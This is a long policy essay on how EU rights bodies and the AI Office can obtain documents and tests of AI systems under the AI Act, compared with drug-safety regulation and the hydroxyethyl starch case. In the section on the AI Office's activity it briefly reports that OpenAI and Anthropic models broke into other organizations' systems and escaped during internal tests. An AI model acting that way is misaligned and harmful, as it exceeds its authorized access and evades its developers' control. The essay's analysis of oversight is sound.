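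According to the amendment's preamble, rights bodies also keep any power they already have to request information directly from companies. A data protection authority therefore loses little, since EU data protection law lets it demand information from anyone who processes personal data. Equality bodies' powers vary much more. An equality body with weak powers may even do better under the new system, because the market surveillance authority can compel a vendor that would have ignored the equality body's request, but it will do worse if that authority is slow or uninterested.

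### What the testing authority can see

The market surveillance authority has much more access than the body that requests the test. Article 74 entitles it to the provider's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, by remote connection where appropriate. It also has the general powers of EU product inspectors, which include buying a product under a false identity and reverse-engineering it. Article 74 lets it do both remotely, so in principle it could subscribe to the CV tool while posing as an employer and test what real customers get.

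Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and it must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The first condition could be an obstacle in a discrimination case, because the equality body is asking whether the tool breaks equality law, not whether it meets the Act's requirements. The authority would probably have to connect the two questions, for example through the Act's rules on bias in training data. Article 74 does not mention model weights.

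The equality body does not get any of this access automatically. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code, and Article 77 extends that duty to any information rights bodies obtain. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler worry that these rules will keep important information from civil society. The equality body could probably announce that the tool gave women lower scores without revealing how it works, but it would be harder to give the rejected applicants the detailed results for a court case.

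A small country's authority may have no laboratory for testing AI. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate EU testing support structures, which can carry out tests for market surveillance authorities and give them technical advice. An equality body cannot make requests to these structures directly.

The same institution could sometimes both request a test and carry it out. For AI used in policing, migration and the courts, the market surveillance authority may be the data protection authority, which is usually also on the Article 77 list. If the CV vendor had built its tool on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office, not a national authority, would supervise the vendor.

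### How an authority comes to suspect a breach

A rights body has no reason to request documents about a system it has never heard of. Complaints are the most obvious way for it to learn that a system exists, but applicants rejected by a hiring tool see only the rejection. From December 2027, employers will have to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, which should at least let applicants know what to complain about.

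Rights bodies also receive information through serious-incident notices. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so the duty is much broader than the Californian reporting duty that did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The authority must then inform the rights bodies on the national list. IHREC wanted it to do so on the same or the next working day.

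This may work when a welfare system wrongly cuts off a thousand families in one weekend. It is less likely to help the women who applied for jobs, because no one sees a small difference in scores, spread over many employers and several years, as an incident.

If a market surveillance authority's own work uncovers a risk to fundamental rights, it must also inform rights bodies and cooperate with them, and it must consult them if the system otherwise complies with the Act. But providers have no duty to notify rights bodies directly, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler question whether the powers in Article 77 will be used much or remain hypothetical. The EU's public database of AI systems will help a little, but rights bodies cannot see its restricted sections, which hold the entries on policing and migration.

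### When the provider says its system is not high-risk

A provider can decide that a system serving a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task or preparatory work for a human assessment. This exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a tool that scores applicants should not qualify. But the provider makes the first decision, and the CV vendor could argue that its product only sorts applications for a recruiter.

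Providers that claim the exemption must write down their assessment and register the system in the EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage companies to claim the exemption without much thought, and noted that by the Commission's own estimate at most 1,485 companies would save €100 each. The registration duty survived, but providers no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. During the negotiations, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued in its open letter *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026) that leaving out this readily available information would complicate oversight. An Irish equality body that finds the CV tool in the database might not be able to tell whether it is offered in Ireland.

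The amendment extended rights bodies' right to documents beyond high-risk systems, a change that IHREC welcomed, so the equality body could ask the market surveillance authority for the vendor's written assessment. The equality body still could not get a test, because Article 77 provides for tests only of high-risk systems. It would first have to persuade the authority to re-examine the vendor's classification under a separate procedure in Article 80.

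### Deadlines, staff and money

Article 77 sets no deadline comparable to the 80 working days in the Digital Services Act. Under the Commission's draft note, a "reasonable time" would have depended on the urgency and complexity of the case and on the market surveillance authority's capacity, so an understaffed authority could take longer and still be within the rules. IHREC asked for maximum time limits and a fast track for urgent risks. Evidence could also be lost during a delay, since employers may delete logs after six months unless other rules require them to be kept longer.

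Some countries may have no authority to receive the request. Governments had until August 2, 2025 to appoint their market surveillance authorities. By June 17, 2026, six of the 27 member states had not designated any authority to enforce the Act and another twelve had only partly done so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that tracks the law's implementation. Some may have caught up since. Until a country appoints an authority to receive requests, its rights bodies cannot use the single channel and have only the powers they had before the Act.

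The Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked all nine Irish rights bodies whether they had received extra resources for their new role. Seven replied, and none of them had received any, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *More resources needed for AI regulators* (2025). Before it was on the list, IHREC had stressed in its *Submission to the Public Consultation on National Implementation of EU Harmonised Rules* that it would need enough money, technical means and staff to do the job fully.

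These shortages affect the test even though another authority runs it, because someone at the equality body still has to read the technical documentation, explain why it is insufficient, comment on the test plan and understand the results. A lawyer who also has a full load of discrimination complaints may never make the reasoned request.

### What is possible before December 2027

The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to countries being slow to set up their authorities. The Commission had given similar reasons when it proposed a delay. In their March 2026 statement on that proposal, Equinet and ENNHRI objected that the duties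 do not depend on those standards, which are voluntary, and that the Commission could have issued its own specifications.

Article 77 has applied since August 2026, as originally scheduled, but it has little practical effect for now. The vendor does not yet have to produce technical documentation or keep logs, and the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk do not yet apply.

The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before December 2, 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. If the vendor had sold even one copy of its CV tool before the 2027 date, it could go on selling the same version without meeting the high-risk requirements. On a plain reading, an equality body could not force a test of that version in 2028, which is why the example above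 needed a redesigned one. Many systems may lose this protection quickly because AI products change often, but the exception gives vendors a reason to describe their updates as minor.

Rights bodies can already make some requests. The Act's bans on certain uses of AI, including most systems that infer people's emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. If a market surveillance authority is investigating an employer over such a system, a rights body can ask to see the information the authority has gathered under the Act. It can also ask for help under the new duty of mutual assistance. For a hiring tool, though, its best option is still to question the vendor or the employers directly, using whatever powers it has under data protection or equality law.

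An authority may have requested a test under Article 77, but that would be surprising, because the power is four months old and the systems it covers will not be legally classed as high-risk until December 2027.

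## General-purpose models and the EU AI Office

Suppose the equality body now receives a different complaint, from women who asked a popular chatbot what salary to request at a job interview and found that it suggests lower figures to them than to men with the same experience. The company that runs the chatbot also developed its underlying model.

The equality body probably cannot get a test under Article 77, which provides for tests only of high-risk systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers AI that employers use to select or manage staff, but not a chatbot that advises job seekers. The body is even less likely to get a test of the underlying model, because the model has no particular use. The Act regulates it separately, as a general-purpose AI model that companies can build into many products.

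The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Every developer of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the most advanced group, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

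Outsiders can ask the AI Office to look at a model, but none of them can make it run a test.

### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on a general-purpose model, the right to complain. The CV vendor would be a downstream provider if it had built its screening tool on a model from OpenAI or Google.

The vendor would have to identify the model's developer, describe the facts, name the rules it thinks the developer broke and give its reasons. It would also have to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission encourages supporting evidence but does not require proof. It will tell complainants if their complaints are ineligible, but Article 89 does not oblige it to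 investigate eligible ones. If it opens formal proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to close them, it must first let the complainant comment.

Few vendors may want to use this right. Complaints are not anonymous, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer can access the file when defending itself. The CV vendor would be accusing a supplier it depends on. It would also be more likely to complain about missing documentation than about the treatment of rejected applicants.

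The applicants and the equality body cannot use this channel. The AI Office has a second form, open to any person or organization, but it covers AI systems and excludes complaints about the duties of model developers. People who work with a developer can report that developer anonymously through a whistleblower tool.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on June 1, 2026 to advise on enforcement. It can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk group. The alert must give the developer's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*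 (2026).

Suspicion is a fairly low bar, which makes sense for experts who have not yet seen inside the model. But an alert does not automatically start a test. Under *Article 90*, the European Commission "may" then use its powers to assess the matter.

The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. One third of the members must authorize the request, which has to show that the information is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office can refuse the request.

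The equality body could write to the panel about the salary advice, but Article 90 gives it no right to an answer. It would also have trouble showing a systemic risk. The Act's definition covers serious effects on fundamental rights, but only if the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can also disadvantage women.

### When documents must come first

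Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds, and the order of steps depends on the ground.

To determine whether a developer has complied with the Act, the AI Office has to start with documents. Article 91, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, lets the Commission request the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office can test the model only if this information is insufficient. For example, if a developer reported that its model gives little help to hackers, the office would first have to ask how the developer tested this. It could run its own test if the answer did not show, say, which version of the model the developer had tested.

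The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It does not have to request documents first or wait for the scientific panel. Article 92 mentions an alert from the panel as a particular reason to investigate, not as a condition. This ground applies only to models in the systemic-risk group, so the AI Office must request documents before it can test any other model.

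On either ground, the office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the Board's approval. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access. In the access request, the office must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusing.

### Access up to the level of an employee

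Article 92 mentions access through an interface, other technical means and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, goes much further by letting the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while testers interact with it. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR similar access.

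Access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. Within that limit, the developer must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the work, and the Commission can set a minimum connection speed. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the testers' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Article 74 sets stricter conditions for national authorities seeking a high-risk system's source code.

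The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's agreements with Anthropic and other companies would presumably count, though they would not automatically exclude it. Many of the people with experience of testing the most advanced models gained it by working with their developers. A developer can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

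Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives the panel or a complainant a right to see the results of an evaluation.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office's powers to enforce the rules on models took effect on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that the office had used its new powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not say which companies received them.

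In October it emerged that the office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's in OpenAI's case. The office had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. That judgment does not yet allow a compliance test, because Article 92 requires that the information the Commission gathered under Article 91 be insufficient. The companies' answers to the formal requests therefore matter more than the documents they volunteered.

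Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped during the companies' own tests. The Act's duties fall on developers that have placed a model on the EU market, and a company may be testing a model it has not released there.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. A Commission spokesperson said on December 4 that both had replied and that the Commission was assessing the answers, according to an AI-written item on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *欧盟委员会称已收到OpenAI和Anthropic答复，正评估两家公司就AI模型侵入其他机构系统事件提供的信息* (2026).

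There is no public sign that the scientific panel has issued an alert or that the AI Office has opened an evaluation of any model. Article 92 does not require the office to announce an evaluation, so one could have started without the public knowing. But in an open letter that Uuk summarized on November 24, three nonprofits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if needed, fines or removal from the market. The nonprofits evidently thought the Commission had only requested information so far.

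The Commission may reasonably want to read a company's answers before demanding its weights. But if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

### Whom an equality body has to ask

The July 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some AI systems, as the European Commission's *Article 75* sets out. The office supervises a system's provider if that company, or another in its group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine, such as an AI feature in Google Search.

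| System | Who supervises its provider |
|---|---|
| CV tool built on a model that the vendor made only for screening CVs | National market surveillance authority |
| CV tool built on another company's general-purpose model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
| CV tool or chatbot built on the provider's own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| AI feature inside a very large platform or search engine | AI Office |

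Even where a system runs on its provider's own model, national authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, in critical infrastructure and in the courts. They are also responsible for certain systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions. The AI Office's complaint page leaves out this last group, as PPC Land noticed, so a customer could easily send a complaint about a bank's AI to the wrong authority. National authorities also continue to supervise employers and other organizations that use a system, unless they belong to the same group as its provider.

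The AI Office therefore supervises the chatbot that gives women lower salary figures. But under Article 77, an equality body must send its requests to the market surveillance authority, and it is not obvious that this means the AI Office. The new article reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the office all the powers of a market surveillance authority under the section of the Act that includes Article 77. But according to Council of the EU slides on the original proposal, the office has these powers without being such an authority. A company or an unwilling official could argue that the office received the powers but not the duty to answer rights bodies.

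On the better reading, the equality body should ask the AI Office, since no national authority supervises this provider. Otherwise the amendment would have left rights bodies with nobody to ask about some of the most widely used AI systems. The safest course is to write to the AI Office and copy the national authority.

The national authority can also refer the case to the AI Office. It must name the company, describe the facts and the rules at issue, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for suspecting a breach. The Office has four months to say whether it will act and must give reasons if it declines.

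The equality body could also use the AI Office's general complaint form. After a complaint, the office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it, even before opening an investigation. It can also inspect the company's offices and appoint outside experts, but it doesn't have to do any of this. An earlier draft of the amendment would have required the office to open proceedings on reasonable suspicion, but negotiators made this optional, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*.

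The equality body's main problem is that its complaint must concern a breach of the AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of other EU laws and of national laws, so it would exclude most discrimination claims. The AI Act's current rules for an ordinary chatbot mainly require transparency and ban a few harmful practices, such as certain kinds of manipulation. A chatbot that suggests lower salaries to women probably doesn't break these rules. The equality body may be able to get documents about the chatbot, but it has no clear way to get it tested.

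The national authority would be in a stronger position with a high-risk CV tool built on another company's model. If it cannot finish its investigation because the model's developer will not hand over information, despite all appropriate efforts to get it, the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access. The office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days.

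### What the code of practice promises evaluators

Outside evaluators can also rely on developers' promises. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign.

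The code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories promise to have both their own staff and qualified, independent evaluators test a model. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if they looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. After release, they promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for judging applications. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as not deliberately misusing confidential user data.

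This is more than most evaluators could otherwise count on, and the promise about retaliation resembles the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed. But the developer chooses the evaluators and initially judges how many are adequate. An evaluator it turns down cannot demand access, whereas the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access under Article 92. The AI Office monitors whether signatories keep to the code, so a rejected evaluator could at least report the rejection to the office.

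The code would not help much with the salary complaint, because discrimination is not one of the four risks that every signatory has to assess. Those risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

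## Drug safety: from a patient's report to a compulsory study

Drug regulators have spent decades building a system that turns patients' reports of side effects into studies. A patient's report does not oblige anyone to study the drug, just as a complaint to the AI Office does not oblige anyone to test a chatbot, but regulators collect the reports in databases and search them for patterns. If they find something worrying, they can order the company to research a drug that is already on sale, and they can take the drug off the market if the results are bad.

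The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national regulators run this system together in the EU, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs it in the US.

### How a suspicion becomes a signal

Suppose a woner starts taking a new blood pressure drug and develops liver inflammation three weeks later. Her doctor suspects the drug, but her other pills or a recent virus could also be the cause. Either of them can report the suspected side effect to the national regulator without proving that the drug caused it, and the report goes into EudraVigilance, the EU's database. The company must also pass on any reports it receives. The deadline for serious ones is 15 days, the same as for most serious-incident notices under the AI Act.

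A single report means little, so regulators look for harms that are reported more often with one drug than with others. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a drug's reports that name a harm divided by the share of all other drugs' reports that name it.

| | Reports naming hepatitis | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new drug | 20 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
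| All other drugs | 400 | 200,000 | 0.002 |

The ratio is 0.02 / 0.002 = 10. If hepatitis made up the same share of reports for the new drug as for the others, the database would contain about two hepatitis reports for the new drug instead of 20.

A drug with only 50 reports would reach the same ratio with a single case, so regulators also want a minimum number of cases. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) described the method in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* and looked for at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a statistical test result that made chance an unlikely explanation. The blood pressure drug easily meets these criteria, and the 95% confidence interval around its ratio is about 6 to 16.

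### Why the ratio does not measure risk

The calculation uses the number of reports, not the number of people who took the drug, so a ratio of 10 does not mean that the drug makes hepatitis ten times as likely. If 100,000 people took the drug and doctors reported every case, 20 reports would mean one case per 5,000 people. If a million people took it, the same 20 reports would mean one case per 50,000, but the ratio would still be 10. In practice, doctors report only some of the cases they see, and nobody knows exactly how many.

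The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to the liver. Suppose half of the drug's 1,000 reports concern a mild rash and arrived after a television program about the rash. Before the program, 20 of 500 reports named hepatitis, a share of 0.04, so the ratio was 20. The rash reports doubled the total, which halved the ratio to 10. A program about hepatitis would probably have raised it.

Reports work best for harms that are easy to connect with a drug. According to FDAnews' *FDA Clarifies Its Approach to Postmarket Studies and Clinical Trials* (2019), the FDA wrote in draft guidance that year that reports may be enough for serious events that are rare, follow soon after a patient starts the drug and seldom happen without it. Hepatitis three weeks after a new prescription might qualify. A heart attack in a 75-year-old probably would not, because a doctor would have little reason to blame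 the drug. Similarly, the women rejected by the CV-screening tool have little reason to suspect it, because an unfair rejection looks just like a fair one.

### From a signal to a study in the EU

A high ratio is a reason to read the 20 reports. Some may be duplicates, and some patients may have had hepatitis before they took the drug. If the reports still suggest that the drug may cause hepatitis, regulators treat them as a safety signal, meaning evidence of a possible harm that is strong enough to justify a closer look.

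EMA's safety committee, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), assesses the signal. It can ask the company for more data, recommend a new warning or conclude that the drug probably did not cause the problem. If the existing evidence is not enough to decide, regulators can impose a post-authorization safety study, which is new research on a drug already on sale.

Regulators can require a study if they have "concerns about the risks" of the drug, even without proof of harm. They must explain their reasons to the company in writing, and the company has 30 days to ask for a chance to respond. If regulators still want the study after reading the response, the study becomes a condition of the drug's marketing authorization, the permission to sell it. For drugs authorized for the whole EU, the European Commission adds the condition.

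The company usually pays for and runs the study, but it cannot design it alone. If the imposed study observes patients in ordinary care, the company must send PRAC a draft protocol. The protocol states which patients the researchers will include, what they will measure and how they will analyze it. (A national regulator reviews the protocol instead if the study takes place only in the country that ordered it.) PRAC has 60 days to respond, and it can object if the design would not answer the question or if the study would serve to promote the drug. The study may start only after PRAC has approved the protocol in writing, and major changes also need approval. Article 77 of the AI Act gives an equality body no comparable veto over a test plan. The company normally has a year after data collection ends to submit its final report.

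In the hepatitis case, the study might compare the health records of 50,000 people who took the new drug with those of 50,000 similar people who took an older one. If 30 people on the new drug and 10 on the older one developed hepatitis, the new drug's users would have three times the risk, not ten, and about four extra cases for every 10,000 people. PRAC could use those figures to weigh the harm against the drug's benefits, which it could not do with the reporting ratio. It might recommend testing patients' livers regularly, limiting the drug to a narrower group of patients or suspending it.

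For more urgent or wider problems, the EU has referrals, which are formal reviews of a drug or a class of drugs. A national government or the European Commission can start an urgent safety referral. Patients and doctors cannot start one, but they have a right to submit evidence once it is underway, and PRAC can hold a public hearing.

### From a signal to a study in the US

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to require safety studies under section 505(o)(3) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency can require a study when it approves a drug, or later if it learns of "new safety information that could indicate a serious potential risk".

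Before requiring a study, the FDA has to consider whether it could get the answer with less effort. Under FDA guidance, the agency asks whether the reports in its database are sufficient, and then whether it could use its active surveillance system, which analyzes large collections of insurance claims and health records. It can require a study only if neither is sufficient. To require a clinical trial, in which researchers assign patients to treatments, it must also find that an observational study would not be enough.

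Article 77 also has an equality body review documents before it can seek a test. But the equality body depends on what the vendor wrote, while the FDA judges evidence that it already holds or can collect itself.

A company that fails to carry out a required study without good cause can face fines and lose the right to sell the drug. The meaning of "good cause" was unclear enough that the FDA published draft guidance on it, *Postmarketing Studies and Clinical Trials* (2023), in July 2023, 16 years after it got the power to require studies. Studies that do not meet the legal test for a requirement are generally "agreed-upon commitments", which the company has consented to.

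Members of the public can file a citizen petition, a formal request that the FDA take a particular action, such as ordering a study or withdrawing a drug. The FDA decides whether to order the study. It must respond to the petition within 180 days, but it can reply that it needs more time. If it denies the petition, the petitioner can go to court, where judges tend to defer to the agency on scientific questions.

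| Who | What they can do in the EU | What they can do in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and doctors | Report a suspected side effect; send evidence to a referral | Report a suspected side effect; file a citizen petition |
| Researchers and charities | Publish findings; send evidence to a referral | Publish findings; file a citizen petition |
| National governments in the EU | Start a referral; impose studies on drugs they have authorized | Not applicable |
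| Drug regulators | Impose a study; approve or reject its protocol | Require a study if reports and active surveillance are insufficient |
| The company | Object in writing; then run the study or risk its authorization | Dispute the requirement; then run the study or risk penalties |

The public can start this process in either system but cannot order a study. A patient still has an advantage over someone who complains about an AI system, because the patient's report stays in the database even if nobody acts on it at the time, and it may become part of a signal as more reports arrive.

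### Hydroxyethyl starch

Doctors gave infusions of hydroxyethyl starch to patients who had lost a lot of blood, to restore the volume of fluid in their veins. The main alternatives are simpler salt solutions called crystalloids, such as saline.

By 2013, large randomized trials had found more kidney problems and more deaths over 90 days among patients given starch than among those given crystalloids. The UK suspended the licences for starch that June, according to the British drug regulator's notice *Hydroxyethyl starch intravenous infusion* (2013). The EU kept starch on the market but restricted its use later that year to protect critically ill patients and people with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

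Side-effect reports would have been a poor way to find this harm. Kidney failure and death are common among patients this ill, so a doctor who lost one had no particular reason to suspect the infusion. The harm became clear only in trials with a comparison group.

Two studies of how hospitals used starch indicated that, despite the restrictions, they were still giving it to critically ill patients and to people with sepsis and kidney injury, according to the Bulgarian Drug Agency's *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market*. On January 12, 2018, according to Mondaq, PRAC responded by recommending that starch be suspended.

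The European Commission did not impose the suspension and instead asked for more work on whether some patients still needed starch and whether stronger safeguards could protect the others. The review ended later in 2018 with new rules. Companies could supply only accredited hospitals, whose staff had to be trained. The companies also had to add more prominent warnings and find out whether the new rules worked.

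This last study was compulsory. EMA made it a condition of the marketing authorizations because starch's benefits outweighed its risks only if hospitals followed the rules. PRAC reviewed and agreed the protocol, as its June 2019 minutes show. The researchers looked back at how accredited hospitals in several countries had used starch. The study's entry in a public register, EMA's *Retrospective, Multinational, Drug Utilisation Study* (2019), includes the original protocol, an updated one and the results, so outsiders can compare the plan with what the companies reported.

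Hospitals were still using starch outside the recommendations, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's summary of the findings (2022). In February 2022 PRAC again recommended suspension (EMA, *PRAC recommends suspending hydroxyethyl-starch solutions for infusion from the market*, 2022). The European Commission made the suspension binding that May but let individual countries delay it for up to 18 months.

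The companies that sold starch had produced the evidence that ended its sale. One case is not enough to show that this happened because PRAC controlled the protocol, but that control did make it harder for the companies to choose an easier question, such as whether doctors had received the training.

The trials had already dealt with whether starch damages kidneys, so the compulsory study tested whether a safeguard that looked good on paper worked in hospitals. AI developers routinely rely on such safeguards. For example, the CV vendor might tell employers that a recruiter must review every rejection, and its risk assessment might depend on that instruction. An order like the one for starch would require the vendor to find out how often recruiters actually review rejections.

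### How long compulsory studies take

The starch case also shows how slow the process can be. Four years passed between PRAC's two recommendations to suspend starch, including about two years and eight months after it agreed on the protocol. Starch remained on sale throughout. PRAC could have insisted on suspending it before the evidence was gathered, but PRAC doesn't make the final decision, and some doctors believed that starch helped certain patients.

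Many American studies have been slow too. *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (Woloshin et al., 2017) followed up 614 studies that companies were required or had agreed to do in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had finished just over half and had not started about a fifth. These figures are old and include voluntary commitments, so they may not describe how companies treat binding requirements today. But they show that even a regulator as powerful as the FDA can wait years for an answer after ordering a study.

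A study can be delayed because researchers struggle to find enough patients, particularly for a rare disease, or because some harms take years to appear. A company also has little reason to hurry a study whose result could reduce its sales, so the deadline matters nearly as much as the order to do the study.

### Studies that do not need the company

EU regulators can now study some questions about a drug without asking the company for permission or data. They use DARWIN EU, a network of hospitals, health databases and other organizations that hold patients' records, which EMA set up in 2022.

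Each organization puts its anonymized records in a common format, runs the same analysis on its own computers and shares only the results. EMA credits this arrangement for the speed of the studies. By 2026 the network had about 40 data partners in 18 European countries, covered more than 250 million patients and had delivered about 110 studies.

EMA's latest annual report covers DARWIN EU and the studies the agency commissions from outside researchers. In the year to February 7, 2026, EMA assessed 108 research topics and sent 88% of them through DARWIN EU. It judged 77% of the 108 topics feasible. By the end of the period, 43 studies were complete and 45 were ongoing, a total 49% higher than before.

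Many of these studies describe how doctors use a drug, without testing whether it causes harm. For example, EMA's *Use of GLP-1 medicines shifts towards obesity treatment in Europe* (November 2026) examined ten years of prescriptions for the class of drugs that includes Ozempic. Such a study can show that the patients taking a drug no longer resemble those in its original trials, which is often the first thing a regulator needs to know.

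Health records show that a doctor prescribed a drug but not whether the patient took it, and they leave out anything the patient never mentioned. DARWIN EU also can't assign patients to treatments, so it can't replace a trial.

Nobody has built anything like this for AI. The closest equivalent for the CV tool would be a network of employers that kept their hiring records in one format and let a regulator run the same analysis on all of them. The regulator could then compare how often the tool rejected women and men without asking the vendor for anything. This would not be especially difficult technically, but many employers have never recorded the necessary information, and no law requires them to join.

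### What the EU's pharmaceutical reform changes

The EU has rewritten its drug laws. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines, the new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on December 3, 2026 and enter into force on December 23. Most of the rules will not apply until December 2028, so the existing rules on safety studies continue for two more years.

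The EU revision keeps the basic system. Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting* described the original proposal as keeping the safety rules much the same, with a few significant changes. EMA will reduce its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, keeping PRAC as one of them.

The power to impose studies becomes somewhat wider. The negotiators' compromise text of February 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), added a category for any other study that would improve the safe and effective use of a drug. This could include testing whether patients do just as well on a lower dose, even if nobody suspects a particular harm. The text also lets regulators order studies of a drug's effects on the environment when new concerns emerge.

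Under the same text, if EMA asks, a company must provide all its sales volume data, broken down by country, and any prescription data it has. A company that withdraws a drug must also declare whether it is doing so because the drug is harmful, does not work or no longer makes commercial sense. AI developers regularly retire models, and no comparable rule requires them to state whether safety was the reason.

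The reform does not give patients a right to order a study.

### Whether the system would work for AI

Several proposals would copy parts of drug regulation for AI. *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a US agency that could keep certain algorithms off the market until their makers had shown in trials that they were safe and effective. *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew on the FDA's methods to propose approval points and continued monitoring for the large models that many products build on.

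One difficulty in applying this process to AI is that a developer can replace a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same. The starch used in hospitals in 2022 was essentially the starch that researchers had tested before 2013, so nine years of evidence all concerned one product. Drug companies must report changes to regulators and often need approval for them. A study of an AI model that took as long as the one on starch would describe a version that nobody uses anymore.

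Updates would also weaken the reporting ratio. Suppose the CV vendor updates its tool every month and a regulator collects 20 complaints about it in a year. That averages fewer than two complaints per version, below the minimum of three cases that Evans and colleagues used. The regulator could combine the versions, but a fault found only in the March version might go unnoticed among complaints about the other 11. Each report would at least have to record the date, so that the regulator could work out which version processed the applicant's CV.

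Testing software is much faster than testing drugs. A researcher can submit 10,000 invented CVs in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk, and can rerun them after every update. If the developer keeps its old versions, a regulator can repeat the test on the exact tool that rejected someone two years ago, whereas a drug trial can't go back and give the same patient a different infusion. Frequent updates are a good reason to avoid four-year studies of AI, but it still makes sense to require shorter ones.

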